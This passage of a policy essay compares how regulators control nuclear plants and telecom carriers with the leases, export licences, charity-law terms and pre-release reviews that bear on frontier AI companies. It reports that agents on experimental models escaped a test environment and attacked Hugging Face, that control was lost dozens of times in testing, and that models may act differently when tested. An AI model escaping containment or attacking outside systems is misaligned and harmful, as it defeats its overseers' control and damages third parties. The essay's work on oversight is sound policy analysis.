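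The commission's staff drafted an order to close the plant and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later the head of reactor regulation accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

When FirstEnergy finally inspected the lid, it found three cracked nozzles, about what the staff had predicted. It also found that boric acid from the leaking coolant had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel, which the staff hadn't predicted. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the pressure, and it had begun to bulge. The commission later estimated, with many caveats, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

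The commission's inspector general investigated why the staff had agreed to wait, and concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The inspector general also found that the commission seemed to have informally adopted an unreasonable standard, requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Meserve (2003), the commission's chairman, quoted these findings in a rebuttal that called most of the report "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He pointed out that the August request allowed operators to justify a later date, that the expert staff had unanimously found the short delay safe, and that nobody on the staff knew about the corrosion. According to ENR, the inspector general's office stood by its report but said it had not found that the staff sacrificed safety.

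Meserve is right that the cavity alone doesn't prove the decision was unreasonable, but the finding about proof doesn't depend on the cavity. The head of reactor regulation had said he couldn't be sure the public was adequately protected without the inspections. Under a "reasonable assurance" standard, that should have been enough to close the plant. Instead, his staff had to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January, and they couldn't, because they had picked the date for practical reasons.

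The technical specifications didn't settle the matter either. They prohibited leaks from the reactor's pressure boundary, but the staff could enforce that limit only if they knew of a leak, and finding one required shutting down the reactor.

GAO found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no guidance for deciding when to close a plant and had instead used its guidance for licence amendments. GAO also concluded that the NRC staff's risk estimate was too low, yet even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts. The NRC (2004) disputed this, saying GAO had overstated its estimate tenfold.

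Resident inspectors had earlier known of boric acid on the reactor's lid and of air monitors clogged with it, but they didn't realise what these signs could mean and didn't fully report them. The commission also inspected the plant less because it rated FirstEnergy a good performer. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) refers to an "institutional failure" in the commission's oversight during the plant's 2000 refuelling. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on the two-year shutdown and restart. According to the NRC, it also agreed to a $28 million settlement after a criminal investigation into misleading statements to the commission.

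### Fewer inspections since 2025

President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2025. The White House order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, sets an 18-month deadline for deciding on a new reactor and enforces its deadlines by capping the fees the commission can collect. Fees covered about 87% of the commission's budget in 2004, so a cap gives it a strong reason to finish on time.

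The president also tightened his control over the regulator. In June 2025 he dismissed a Democratic commissioner, Christopher Hanson, whose term ran to 2029. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews all the commission's draft rules and that Trump has replaced its chair. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, an official from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, reportedly expected the commission to "rubberstamp" designs the Department of Energy had already approved.

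The rule that followed is more cautious than that remark. Applicants may rely on data from government demonstration reactors, but must still meet every requirement and identify differences that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). In November 2026 the commission also limited its independent safety committee's work to novel and safety-significant questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

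The inspection changes matter more for plants already running. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a 38% cut in routine inspection hours, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) adds that resources for security inspections will fall by half and that a combined engineering inspection will take place only every three years. Next-generation reactors may not need resident inspectors.

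Other changes were still proposals when the commission announced them:

- revised rules on reporting non-emergency events and on imposing new requirements on existing plants, which gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists among many others
- licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20, according to American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*
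- an end to the 50-year-old principle of keeping radiation exposure to a minimum, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026).

The commission can still close a plant. Even its newer rules for advanced reactors, in eCFR, require an operator that falls below an equipment limit to shut down or take a permitted remedy. The reforms mostly affect how much the commission knows and how freely it can act. The commission justifies fewer inspections by the industry's strong safety record, which may be reasonable for most plants, but Davis-Besse also received fewer inspections because of its good record.

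### China Telecom's American licence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) supervises phone companies much less closely. Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a company needs the FCC's authorization to carry calls between the United States and other countries. The FCC grants authorization if it finds the service is in the public interest, and does not post resident inspectors afterwards.

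If the applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC consults a group of security agencies called Team Telecom, which the Justice Department leads with the Defense and Homeland Security departments. The agencies can recommend that the FCC refuse the application, but more often they negotiate a security agreement on matters such as where the company stores Americans' call records and who can see them. The FCC then makes compliance a condition of the authorization, so a company that breaks the agreement can lose its authorization.

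China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, signed a security agreement in 2007. A Senate subcommittee reported in June 2020 that Team Telecom had made only two site visits to the company since the signing. A subsidiary of another state carrier, China Unicom, had no security agreement, so the agencies in Team Telecom had no agreed right to monitor it. Team Telecom was an informal arrangement with few staff until April 2020, when President Trump made it a formal committee with deadlines.

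That same month, the agencies recommended revoking China Telecom's authorization. The FCC revoked it in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the services covered by the authorization. It found that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications, that the company had wilfully broken two of the five provisions in its 2007 agreement, and that its statements to the US government had been unreliable. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022. The judges accepted that the FCC could rely on written submissions without a live hearing, and could reasonably decide that new promises from a company it didn't trust would not solve the problem.

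The FCC had the authority to end the service, but it did so 18 months after the agencies recommended it, and for years before that the agencies had barely checked whether the company was complying. The revocation applied only to services licensed under Section 214, which doesn't cover running data centres, so the company could keep that business.

### Britain's order to remove Huawei

Britain faced a different problem because Huawei, the company it was worried about, supplied equipment for British networks but didn't run them. Also, since 2003 most British telecoms operators have worked under a general permission with standard conditions and haven't needed individual licences.

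British officials had unusually good access to Huawei's products. From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire examined the company's source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and a government-led board oversaw it. The board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because Huawei's engineering was poor and partly because the centre could not reliably confirm that the code it examined was the code running in the networks.

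In July 2020 the British government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had just restricted Huawei's supply of chips, and officials doubted they could vouch for the replacement chips. Parliament gave the government the power to order the removal in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, and in October 2022 the government issued legally binding directions to 35 operators. An operator that disobeys risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day if the breach continues.

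Operators have largely complied, but sometimes late. The government postponed the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the *core*, the central part of a network that routes traffic, from January to December 2023. BT, one of the largest operators, still missed it. By then it had moved nearly all its core traffic to other equipment, but some older 2G and 3G services still depended on Huawei.

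Operators had warned in 2020 that a much faster removal would cut off customers, so the government accepted years of what it regarded as a security risk.

### Would the same conditions work for AI?

Reactor operators can measure coolant pressure with a gauge, and physical theory explains how changes in it can lead to an accident. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a score on a test, such as one of how much the model helps a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. The score can change with the wording of the questions or the tools the model can use, and nobody can calculate the probability of an attack from it. A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

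Other limits are easier to write. A regulator can check whether the company ran the agreed tests before release, whether a biology filter is on and how many people can copy the weights. An AI version of rule 50.59 could let the company change a chatbot's tone without prior approval, but require a licence amendment before it weakened a filter or gave the model new tools. These conditions are useful, although they control the company's conduct better than the model's abilities.

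Inspectors would be easy to place in an AI company's offices, and they could see whether it was using an unreleased model internally, which a rule that applies only at release might miss. But access was not enough at Davis-Besse, where inspectors had seen the boric acid, or in Oxfordshire, where the centre had Huawei's source code. An AI inspector would need enough technical help to interpret a strange test result. Employees would also need a safe way to report what inspectors overlook, since a tip revealed more at Peach Bottom than routine inspection did.

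Putting the burden of proof on the applicant may be the most useful feature to copy. If the company on the campus needed a licence to release its model, it would have to show why a model that failed its own biological-risk test was safe enough, and the regulator could refuse without proving that anyone would build a weapon. Deciding what evidence is enough would be difficult, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless in every use. A regulator that insisted on such proof would ban all of these models. Without a clear standard, however, it might end up like the staff in 2001, defending a date against a confident company with a lot of money at stake.

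An AI regulator could also start with smaller sanctions, such as limiting a model to vetted customers, capping the number of users or switching off one feature, before suspending the whole service. Suspension works when the company runs the model on its own servers. If the company has published the weights, others can keep running the model, so the licence is in effect a one-off approval.

A regulator is also more willing to close something that people can replace. Peach Bottom's owner could buy electricity elsewhere and China Telecom's customers could switch carriers, but Britain had to give its operators years to replace Huawei. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch in minutes, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model can't. A regulator might therefore require important customers to keep a tested alternative, although that alternative may have the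 same dangerous abilities.

| Decision | While the company keeps the weights | After it publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Yes, if each release needs permission | No |
| Require or change safeguards | Yes, by changing the conditions | Only on the company's own service |
| Withdraw a deployed model | Yes, by suspending the licence | Only from the company's own service |
| Obtain test results and incident reports | Yes, through reports and inspectors | Yes, but only what the company knows |
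| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | Only if a condition provides for it | The state can run its own copy |

After an outage, American phone companies already have to restore certain government lines before other customers' lines, which is a condition of the kind in the last row.

### The advocates' reply

The United States has no AI licence of this kind, and its order on reviewing models before release expressly disclaims one. The idea has had industry support, though. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* as one way to enforce safety standards for the most capable models.

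Advocates can use the objection about copying to argue for licensing. Because nobody can recall published weights, the government has to act before release, which it can do through a licence but not through later fines or lawsuits.

Britain licenses nuclear sites largely through *safety cases*, in which the operator sets out the hazards of its plant and argues, with evidence, that it has controlled them. The regulator doesn't need to write every limit in advance, because the operator proposes limits and has to defend them. An AI company knows its model better than any official, so it makes sense for the company to do this work. Aghion and Tirole's exception applies here, since the government only has to check the company's evidence before approving anything.

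This seems to put the burden of argument on the right party. It is less persuasive about enforcement, because a licence doesn't bind a developer abroad who publishes a model for anyone to download. Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition, since they can best afford to prepare safety cases. A threshold based on capability or computing power would exempt small developers, but it would need regular revision as smaller models improved.

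Davis-Besse raises a further doubt, because the commission hesitated even though the operator bore the burden of proof. An AI regulator would face similar pressure at every major release, probably with less time and weaker science. The licence could reduce that pressure by adopting a rule like those in nuclear technical specifications. If a model failed an agreed test, the company could not release it until an official at the regulator signed a written permission.

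## Conditions on land, chips and corporate approvals for AI companies

American law doesn't require a licence for frontier models as such, but the companies that build them need other permissions, and governments can ask for something in return. A developer needs a lease to use federal land, and a company needs an export licence to put advanced American chips in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to object to its 2025 reorganisation.

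### Leases on federal land

In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where private companies could build frontier AI data centres. The companies would own what they built, and pay all the costs and a market price for the land. As far as the law and national security allowed, the departments were to write certain terms into the leases, including:

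- security standards for the site that covered model weights as well as buildings and equipment
- an agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to help it evaluate models for national-security risks
- disclosure of investors, and limits on any whom the departments distrusted on security grounds
- government access to models developed on the site, for national-security work, at market rates or better
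- a plan to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms.

If the campus lease had followed this order, the institute could have helped test the new model and might have seen it fail on biological risk. But like Biden's 2023 reporting order, this order didn't require models to pass the tests, so the company could still have released the model. The order also set no penalty for breaking these terms, so each lease would have had to set one.

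President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before it had produced any leases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to its diversity and climate requirements, but the revocation also removed its security and evaluation terms. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, also favours building on federal land. It offers large projects loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives (Federal Register, 2025), and doesn't require leases to cover model evaluations or government access to models. Companies are now offered more support with fewer conditions by default, though a department can still negotiate any terms it wants.

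The Department of Energy chose four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In September it asked for proposals for all but Paducah, which it left for later, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). In July 2026 the department's nuclear security agency picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). Nine days later the department announced that the investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a $100 billion complex at Paducah, a former uranium plant (*Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus*, 2026). At Oak Ridge, the department decided not to accept the proposals it had requested, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center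 investment in Oak Ridge*.

It is unclear whether any of these deals will reserve computing power for the government, let officials inspect the models or allow a public takeover. The announcements focus on electricity, jobs and private investment. The law allows such terms because the Energy Department can lease surplus property on whatever conditions it thinks will promote national security or the public interest.

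The government has a stronger right over data centres on military land. In October 2025, the Air Force offered companies land for data centres at five bases. Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, the main statute for such leases, the military must keep the right to revoke a lease at any time, unless the department decides that waiving it would help national defence or the public interest. Banks lending billions for a data centre would presumably insist on that exception, because the military could otherwise close the building at will.

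Brookfield, an investor, and Amentum, an engineering contractor, are taking the land, but neither develops frontier models. A promise from either about model releases would have no effect unless it passed the promise on to the AI company that rents the chips. Biden's order partly addressed this by allowing different companies to own and operate a data centre and applying the evaluation term to both. But a third company could still train the model there as a customer, and the government would need that customer's signature as well.

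### Export licences for campuses abroad

The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced AI chips and can attach conditions to each licence. Export law keeps individual licences confidential, so the public learns the conditions only when companies or officials describe them.

Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, set the pattern in April 2024. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the two companies signed an assurance agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 accepted security duties and agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages in London if G42 broke its promises. Microsoft was therefore responsible for policing a company in which it had a large financial stake. The US government relied on its own power over the chips, which Microsoft still needed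 licences to ship.

Reuters reported one such licence in December 2024, for a data centre that Microsoft ran in the Emirates. Microsoft had to bar people from countries under American arms embargoes, anyone on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and people working for the Chinese government or for organisations headquartered in China. These conditions restrict who can access the chips, and a company can enforce them with passport checks, customer records and locked doors. They would not have stopped an approved customer from running a dangerous model on the chips.

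The Trump administration kept this approach and approved far more chips. Microsoft said that in September 2025 it received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, on top of 21,500 under Biden. In November 2025 Commerce approved sales directly to two Gulf companies, G42 and the Saudi state-backed Humain, of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips each. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

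Commerce can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction for breaking a licence condition, so a breach involving $1 billion of chips could cost $2 billion. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice and bar a company from receiving any American exports. Revoking a licence doesn't recover chips already installed in Abu Dhabi, but the owner of the building that houses them has good reason to keep Commerce satisfied, because it will need parts and software updates, and will want newer chips within a few years.

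If the company on the campus opened a second campus in the Emirates, Commerce could probably make the export licence conditional on the company not using the exported chips to run any model that had failed an agreed biological-risk test. The licence terms that have become public include no such condition. Even if one did apply, the company could still serve the model from its chips in the United States, which need no export licence.

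Export licences can also cover model weights. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models to many countries, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The rule exempted published weights, so a company could have avoided the requirement by publishing its model's weights.

### The attorneys general and OpenAI

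The conditions on OpenAI come from charity law. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with assets in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its commercial business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it agreed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control. Both then agreed not to object, on the terms set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

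Under these terms the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. When the directors decide such matters, they must ignore stockholders' financial interests, which they would normally weigh.

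The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and can't be a director of the company. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives the papers the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they get about safety. Unlike most observers, he can report what he hears to a committee that can stop a release.

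The attorneys general can't stop one themselves. What they get is mostly information:

- California gets 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the foundation's special voting rights or a move out of the state. It can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense.
- California also gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.
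- The company's senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and some foundation directors twice a year.
- Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

Neither set of terms requires OpenAI to send the attorneys general its test results.

If OpenAI released a model that the committee had ordered it to hold back, California could ask the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the memorandum, which sets no fine. California also reserved all its other rights, and could argue that its promise not to object to the reorganisation depended on OpenAI's assurances. But a court might well refuse to undo the reorganisation after investors have bought shares in the new company, because doing so would be very disruptive. As supervisors of charities, both attorneys general can also sue directors who betray a charity's purpose.

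An attorney general would find it harder to challenge OpenAI if the committee reviewed a model that had failed a biological-risk test and approved it anyway, because OpenAI would have followed the procedure the terms require. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the directors' decision was so bad that it breached their duty to the mission.

### The committee's first year

Critics doubted from the start that the committee would restrain the company. The campaigner Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the deal by campaigners after a year, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The second director to sit only on the foundation's board, the AI safety researcher Paul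 Christiano, joined it and the safety committee in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for that appointment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

OpenAI has held back models since the deal. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused some internal work (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It then concluded that Astra did reach that level and released it on 3 September with stronger protections (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026). At the end of September it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety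 concerns*).

OpenAI presented these as the company's own decisions, and the committee doesn't appear to have publicly overruled management. The committee may still have influenced those decisions, because managers may hold back a model they expect it to refuse.

The most serious incident of the year happened during testing, without a model release. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops and releases models, so it could have demanded better containment beforehand. But it could not have halted the experiment without knowing that something had gone wrong.

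California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the allegation is right, neither regular meetings with OpenAI's managers nor subpoenas got California the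 information it wanted.

Bonta sued under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to any business, rather than under the memorandum. One likely reason is that these laws offer remedies the memorandum lacks. He is asking for court orders, repayment of improper gains and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted each misled customer as a violation. The court orders would matter more to OpenAI because they could dictate how it tests its models.

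The committee also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Their account is one side of a dispute over why they were fired, but a committee of part-time directors would struggle to find problems that staff had stopped mentioning.

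### What each permission reaches

| Decision | Lease on Biden's terms | Chip export licence | Attorneys general's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | No | Not on the known terms | The safety committee can; the attorneys general would have to go to court |
| Require or change safeguards | Only security for the site and the weights | Only security for the chips and checks on who uses them | The committee can |
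| Withdraw a deployed model | No | No, though losing the licence would cut off future chips | The committee probably can |
| Obtain test results and incident reports | Through joint evaluations | Reports on the chips and their users | The committee's chair gets what the board gets; the attorneys general get meetings and notices |
| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | Access to models at market rates or better | No | No |

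The last column would apply to the company on the campus only if it had charitable assets and wanted to reorganise them, because an ordinary start-up doesn't need an attorney general's approval to restructure.

### Moving the weights

Land and chips are inputs, and once a company has trained a model, it no longer needs the building where it did so. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 27 minutes. If the government cancelled the campus lease when the company announced the release of its failed model, the company could be running the model elsewhere within hours, provided it had chips there.

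Conditions on inputs can still control releases after the weights leave the site if they bind the company itself. For example, "The tenant shall not release any model that it trained in this building without passing the agreed test" applies wherever the company keeps the weights, whereas "No failed model may run in this building" would stop having any effect once they leave. Biden's order worded its condition on evaluations in the first way, covering any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site. A lease could use the same words for releases.

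A promise like that is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it. Losing the lease would hurt the company, which has spent billions on buildings it can't move. But the government paid for a fifth of the campus, and closing it would punish a release it had already failed to prevent, so the company might reasonably bet that the government wouldn't do it. The penalties suggested for a golden share, a fixed payment or an early court order, would be more credible.

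A lease can also forbid the company to copy weights off the site without permission. The operator can help enforce this by limiting how fast data leaves the secure area. At 100 megabits a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours, compared with 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, which gives guards time to notice. Such a limit is more practical on a training campus than on one that serves millions of customers and has to send out a great deal of data all day. The limit also fails if the company trained the model across several sites and already has a copy at each.

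A more serious problem is that a company can decline the federal land. If the burden of a release condition outweighs the time and electricity the federal site saves, the company will build on private land, where its competitors never faced the condition. The government has more leverage over chip exports, because foreign buyers have few other sources of comparable chips, but that leverage covers only what happens overseas. The terms on OpenAI still apply if the model's weights are moved, because they bind the people who decide on a release. The attorneys general could get those terms only because OpenAI needed something from them in 2025, and it may not need anything from them again.

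A government with land to offer could keep some of its leverage by leasing the land in phases, as will happen at Savannah River. If the second phase depended on how the tenant and its customers had handled models trained in the first, a company that wanted to keep growing there would have a reason to keep its promises even after the model weights had been moved off the site.

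## Government review of models before release

A government can also ask to review a model before its release. In 2026 the US government did this regularly with the leading AI companies, although no federal law required them to take part.

### Access, evaluation, advice and consent

People use the word "review" for four things. If the company on the campus lets federal testers use its new model a month before launch, the testers have *access*. If they run their own experiments to measure how much the model helps a novice make a pathogen, that is an *evaluation*. If they tell the company that its filters are too weak, that is *advice*. The government has a right of *consent* only if the company may not release the model until officials agree.

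Of the four, only consent is a control right over the release. In Aghion and Tirole's model, access and evaluation raise E, the chance that the government understands the choice, but the company still makes the choice. Even if federal testers proved that the campus model was dangerous, the company could launch it without telling them first.

China comes close to requiring government consent before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Much of the assessment concerns political content.

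### The testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the US government. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research and feedback on safety. The institute claimed no veto over releases. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and continued the testing.

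Advice from testers can be valuable. In 2025 the center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a known way of hijacking such agents could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI had good reason to take that advice, since the flaws endangered its own customers and cost little to fix. A company would lose much more by following such advice if it had already announced a launch date for a model that failed a biological-risk test.

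### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on 2 June 2026. The order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before release. A draft that Politico published in May would have given it 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* relays an account that Trump delayed signing that draft after industry objections, including from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

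The order sets up a process in three steps:

1. The government runs classified tests of how well models can hack, and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, has the leading role, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.
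2. A developer can ask the government whether its model has reached that level.
3. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Partners presumably get access first so that banks and software companies can find their own security holes before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic was already doing this with its model Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that it added 150 organisations to the small group with access on the day of the order.

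Every step is optional for the developer. The order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause stops officials from using the order to build a licensing system, but it does not remove their powers under other laws.

The order would probably not have caught the failed model on the campus, because the classified tests measure hacking and the model failed on biology. Unless it was also good at hacking, it would not have been a covered frontier model, and the company would have had nothing to submit.

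### The August framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details. On 4 August officials went through a draft in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only companies that might take part would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

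Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. A published hacking test would show attackers what to try, and companies could train their models to do well or badly on it. But this doesn't justify hiding which models qualify, what officials do with an alarming result, or whether they treat rival companies alike. France lost its golden share in Elf-Aquitaine because of similar vagueness, even though the public could read about that power.

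Secrecy also makes the review hard for anyone else to use. A hospital that hears the government has reviewed a model can't find out whether officials tested it for a month or only briefly, and may assume that they approved the model.

### Which releases changed

Several models came out late or to fewer people in 2026. The government caused some of these delays and restrictions, and the companies chose the others.

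| Model | Government's part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Imposed export controls | Off the market until Anthropic had strengthened security |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (July) | Worked closely with OpenAI before the launch | Reportedly delayed; launched on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber (July) | Had access before release | No reported delay |
| Anthropic's Mythos (before June) | None reported as the cause | Anthropic limited it to trusted partners |
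| OpenAI's Astra (August) | None reported as the cause | OpenAI held it for more tests, then released it in September |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | None reported as the cause | OpenAI shelved it |

The June case is the only one in which the government clearly overrode a company, and it did so through export controls rather than the review process. Export law governs what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, not what Americans buy at home, but a company that serves the whole world through one website can't easily cut off only its foreign customers. Forlini reports that the controls "effectively" took both models off the market, and that the government then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned.

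GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware reported that the government had delayed its release, but OpenAI took part in the process, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have waited anyway. Google's model shows that early access doesn't have to slow a release.

OpenAI presented the decisions on the two Astra models as its own. The day after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, Sam Altman told CNBC that pacing progress "sometimes" meant not training a model (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These decisions are good news for safety but weak evidence about government control, because a company that holds back a model voluntarily can reverse that decision.

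### Is voluntary review compulsory in practice?

Lawyers doubted from the start that companies could really say no. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the process "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". TechTarget raised the same doubt about companies that work for federal agencies or bid for their contracts. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

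1. The government can hurt a company badly by other means.
2. A company that refuses review has to allow for the chance that officials will use them.
3. Review costs the company much less than punishment would.
4. A sensible company therefore submits its models, whatever the order states.

The first premise is well supported, because within four months in 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and then forced two of its models off the market.

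The second is plausible but untested, because no company is known to have refused a review. The supply-chain designation followed a dispute over contract terms, and the export controls concerned models already released.

The third depends on how the company fears officials would respond if it refused a review. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion a year. Waiting 30 days would cost about $164 million, or less if the company's own safety tests take that long anyway. If officials responded to a refusal by taking the model off the market for three months, the company would lose $500 million, so it should accept the review if it thinks the chance of that is above about one in three. If they shut down its whole $20 billion-a-year business for three months, it would lose $5 billion, so a chance of just over 3% would be enough reason to accept.

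The best reply is that this argument shows why a company would give the government access to its model for evaluation, but not why it would need the government's consent to release it. It would need consent only if officials would also punish a company that took part, heard their warning and released the model anyway. They might if the warning was bad enough, but that depends on the president's mood as much as on the test result, and Trump promised in September 2026 that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

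A company penalised for skipping a review could also go to court. Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and officials would have to explain why their own order calls the review voluntary. But Lin's final ruling came more than five months after Anthropic sued, and a frontier model may be out of date by then.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed the order when Trump signed it, but they would have done so whether they liked it or were afraid to object. Giving the government access looks close to compulsory for a large company with government business, but the government can't count on a veto.

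### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

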